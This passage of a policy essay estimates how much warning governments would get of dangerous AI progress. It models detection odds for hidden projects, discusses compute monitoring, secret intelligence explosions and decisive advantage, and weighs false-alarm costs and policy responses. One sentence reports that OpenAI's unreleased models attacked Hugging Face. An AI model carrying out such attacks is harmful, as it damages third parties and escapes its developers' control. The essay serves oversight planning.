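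Estimates of this rate can go out of date quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, gives METR's original doubling time as 7 months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. It puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November 2026. The Institute for Progress was still using the 7-month figure that August. An official who relied on it would expect a tenfold increase to take about 23 months, nearly twice as long as at the newer rate.

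A tenfold increase in task length means that a year-old test result is weak evidence of what the developer has today. The increase doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, because task length doesn't measure danger.

### The odds of finding a hidden project in time

A simple model shows how the chance of discovery builds up. Suppose outsiders have the same chance, p, of detecting a hidden project each month, and that the months are independent. The chance that they find it within n months is 1 − (1 − p)^n. All the detection rates here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones:

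| Monthly chance of detection | Found within one year | Found within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 38% |
| 5% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 72% | 92% |

A discovery in the last month would usually be useless, though. If the project needs T months to reach the dangerous capability, and outsiders need R months to confirm, decide and respond, only the first T − R months count:

chance of timely warning = 1 − (1 − p)^(T − R)

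At 5% a month, the results are:

| | Outsiders need 9 months to act | Outsiders need 3 months to act |
|---|---|---|
| Project needs 24 months | 54% | 66% |
| Project needs 12 months | 14% | 37% |

Acting faster helps in both cases, but much more against the shorter project. If AI shortens projects, governments may gain more from preparing their response than from modestly improving their satellites.

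The assumption that detection in each month is independent is doubtful, because a project that has stayed hidden for a year is probably good at hiding. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless, with a 10% monthly chance of detection, and the other half are impossible to find. The average chance in the first month is still 5%, but outsiders would find only 36% of the projects within one year and 46% within two, and never more than half.

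The chance of detection can also change as a project develops. It may be highest in the early months, because buying the chips involves sellers, transport and payments, and building the site involves contractors. Later, the project might become harder to detect because it needs fewer people as its models take over the research. But if it has to expand to test its ideas at scale, detection could become more likely over time.

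Signals may not be independent. Two independent signals that each had a 5% chance of detecting a project in a given month would together have a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.95²). Koopmanschap and Barten expect independent methods to add up in this way, but their own analysis shows how some of them fail together. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site's cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and its power use blends in with that of ordinary customers, so satellite analysts and electricity companies would tend to miss the same small sites. A defector's report is more independent of satellite and electricity monitoring.

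### A hidden project and a known leader

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes both kinds of developer. The group expects that without the 2029 deal between the United States and China, AI companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030. A covert project that started with about 0.25% of the world's compute would probably need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage is harder to achieve than automated research, so the two periods aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between them is very large.

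The hidden project is slow because it is short of chips. It can't easily buy more without risking exposure, and its old ones wear out. A leading company, by contrast, has the chips, the staff, the best models and a record of which experiments worked. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it plausible that companies would want to automate AI research in secret if this produced extremely powerful AI after a few months. Outsiders would then have only those months to notice and respond.

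Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose the hidden project needs ten years and outsiders need two years to respond. That leaves eight years to find it, and even a 1% monthly chance of detection gives a 62% chance of timely warning. Now suppose a known company needs 12 months and outsiders need nine months to respond. That leaves three months, so the monthly chance of detection would have to be more than 27% to give the same 62% chance. Outsiders already know that the company exists, so they have to detect the change in what its models can do. In Anthropic's case, that change took 13 months.

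Knowing the company helps because officials know whom to question, whistleblowers can name a firm that people have heard of, and evaluators may already work there. The response could also be quicker under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, in which an operator could cut the power to every chip in a monitored data centre from a single point. But such a regime would need an international agreement. Without one, a government would first have to establish its authority to order a shutdown.

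This comparison depends on the hidden project staying small. If a state could hide several million chips, or steal a leading company's best model and methods, it might need far less than a decade. The comparison also depends on compute remaining a bottleneck for research, which is disputed.

### How soon could the danger arrive?

People who expect AI to automate AI research think warning times will shrink sharply. Two years of progress might take one year, then six months, then three. If a company were improving its models four times as fast as before, a 13-month lag would hide more than four years of progress at the old rate.

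METR's November report on Anthropic moved several researchers towards this view. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15–1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. He has since said he was seriously wrong, and 80,000 Hours reports that he now gives much more weight to superintelligence arriving within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that a company will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude could be leading most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

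Other forecasts leave more time. The Institute for Progress cites a simple METR model in which AI has automated over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The institute adds that full automation might only keep progress at its current pace if further improvements become harder to find. The five years between 2027 and 2032 could determine whether most of the responses discussed here are possible.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to extrapolating from benchmarks because new data from inside OpenAI and Google show that models complete much shorter tasks in messy real work than in tests. From June to October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to read the tenfold figure as a tenfold gain in useful work. But Naam uses little or no data from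 Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so the argument doesn't directly contradict what METR found there.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. A model might design a drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to run them.

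They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat such tests regularly, partly to get early warning of self-improving AI. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* made a similar case about society and predicted that transformative effects would take decades.

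Slow adoption gives more warning of some dangers than others. A new model can't reorganise hospitals or armies until people adopt it, which would give observers time to notice. A cyberattack requires much less cooperation. OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used them, so slow adoption would not have delayed the harm. The argument about open-ended research is more relevant to warning time, because it implies that the final steps of automation could take longer than we would expect from the test scores. But METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while AI was mainly assisting human researchers, which complicates that argument.

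### The cost of a false alarm

Outsiders could gain time by acting before they are sure, but they would then act on more false alarms. The Institute for Progress mentions lost economic growth and delayed cures for disease among the harms of a slowdown, and *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. But doing nothing can also lead to bad policy. The Institute for Progress worries that a visible disaster would push politicians into crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

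Suppose an action brings a benefit B if the alarm is true and a cost C if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when:

chance that the alarm is true > C ÷ (B + C)

As an invented example, let B be 50. An inspection that costs 1 is worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above 2%, and a long pause that costs 20 is worthwhile only if it is above 29%. A 14% chance, like that of the suspect flagged by the hypothetical test at the start, would therefore justify an inspection but not a pause. The benefit of each action also shrinks as time runs out, because an inspection that finds the project a week too late does little good.

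Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a monthly test flags 1% of innocent developers each time, and its errors are independent from month to month, it will flag about 21% of them at least once in two years. An agreement that treated each flag as an emergency would soon lose support.

### Ways to gain time

Governments could make some decisions in advance. The Institute for Progress proposes specifying which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, developing applications, or making AI safer. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance might still accept the same threshold, because those who expect slow progress think nobody will reach it soon.

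A threshold would shorten the time needed to decide, but only if it comes with a clear response and someone trusted measures whether it has been crossed. Anthropic had a threshold but hadn't announced what it would do after crossing it.

Permanent inspectors would reduce the lag at known companies. Scher points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have a similar role but no legal authority.

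Monitoring by intelligence agencies is more useful for hidden projects. The Institute for Progress recommends that US agencies gather better intelligence on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START offer a model, since they allowed each side to use its own surveillance and forbade the other to interfere with it. But this monitoring would target foreign developers, and the companies that may leave the least time to act are mostly American.

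Governments could also prepare before any warning comes, by building and testing verification equipment now instead of spending the first 1–2 years of a crisis on it. The Institute for Progress wants a fully verifiable data centre and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that would help to lead this work. The institute also wants to extend the American lead over China, so that the United States could slow down without being overtaken. A longer lead would give the United States more time before a rival caught up, but it wouldn't give outsiders any more warning about the leader.

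Other proposals would slow the dangerous work itself. Scher informally guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, as companies and investors withdrew. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a project that would have taken one year would take at least ten. Progress might fall by less, because AI systems could replace some of the missing researchers. *Plan A* would delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Governments would then learn sooner what the leading companies had achieved, but a hidden project could read the same research and might advance faster as a result.

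Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. If companies have already repaired software and governments can already produce vaccines quickly, a dangerous model would do less harm even if nobody had detected it.
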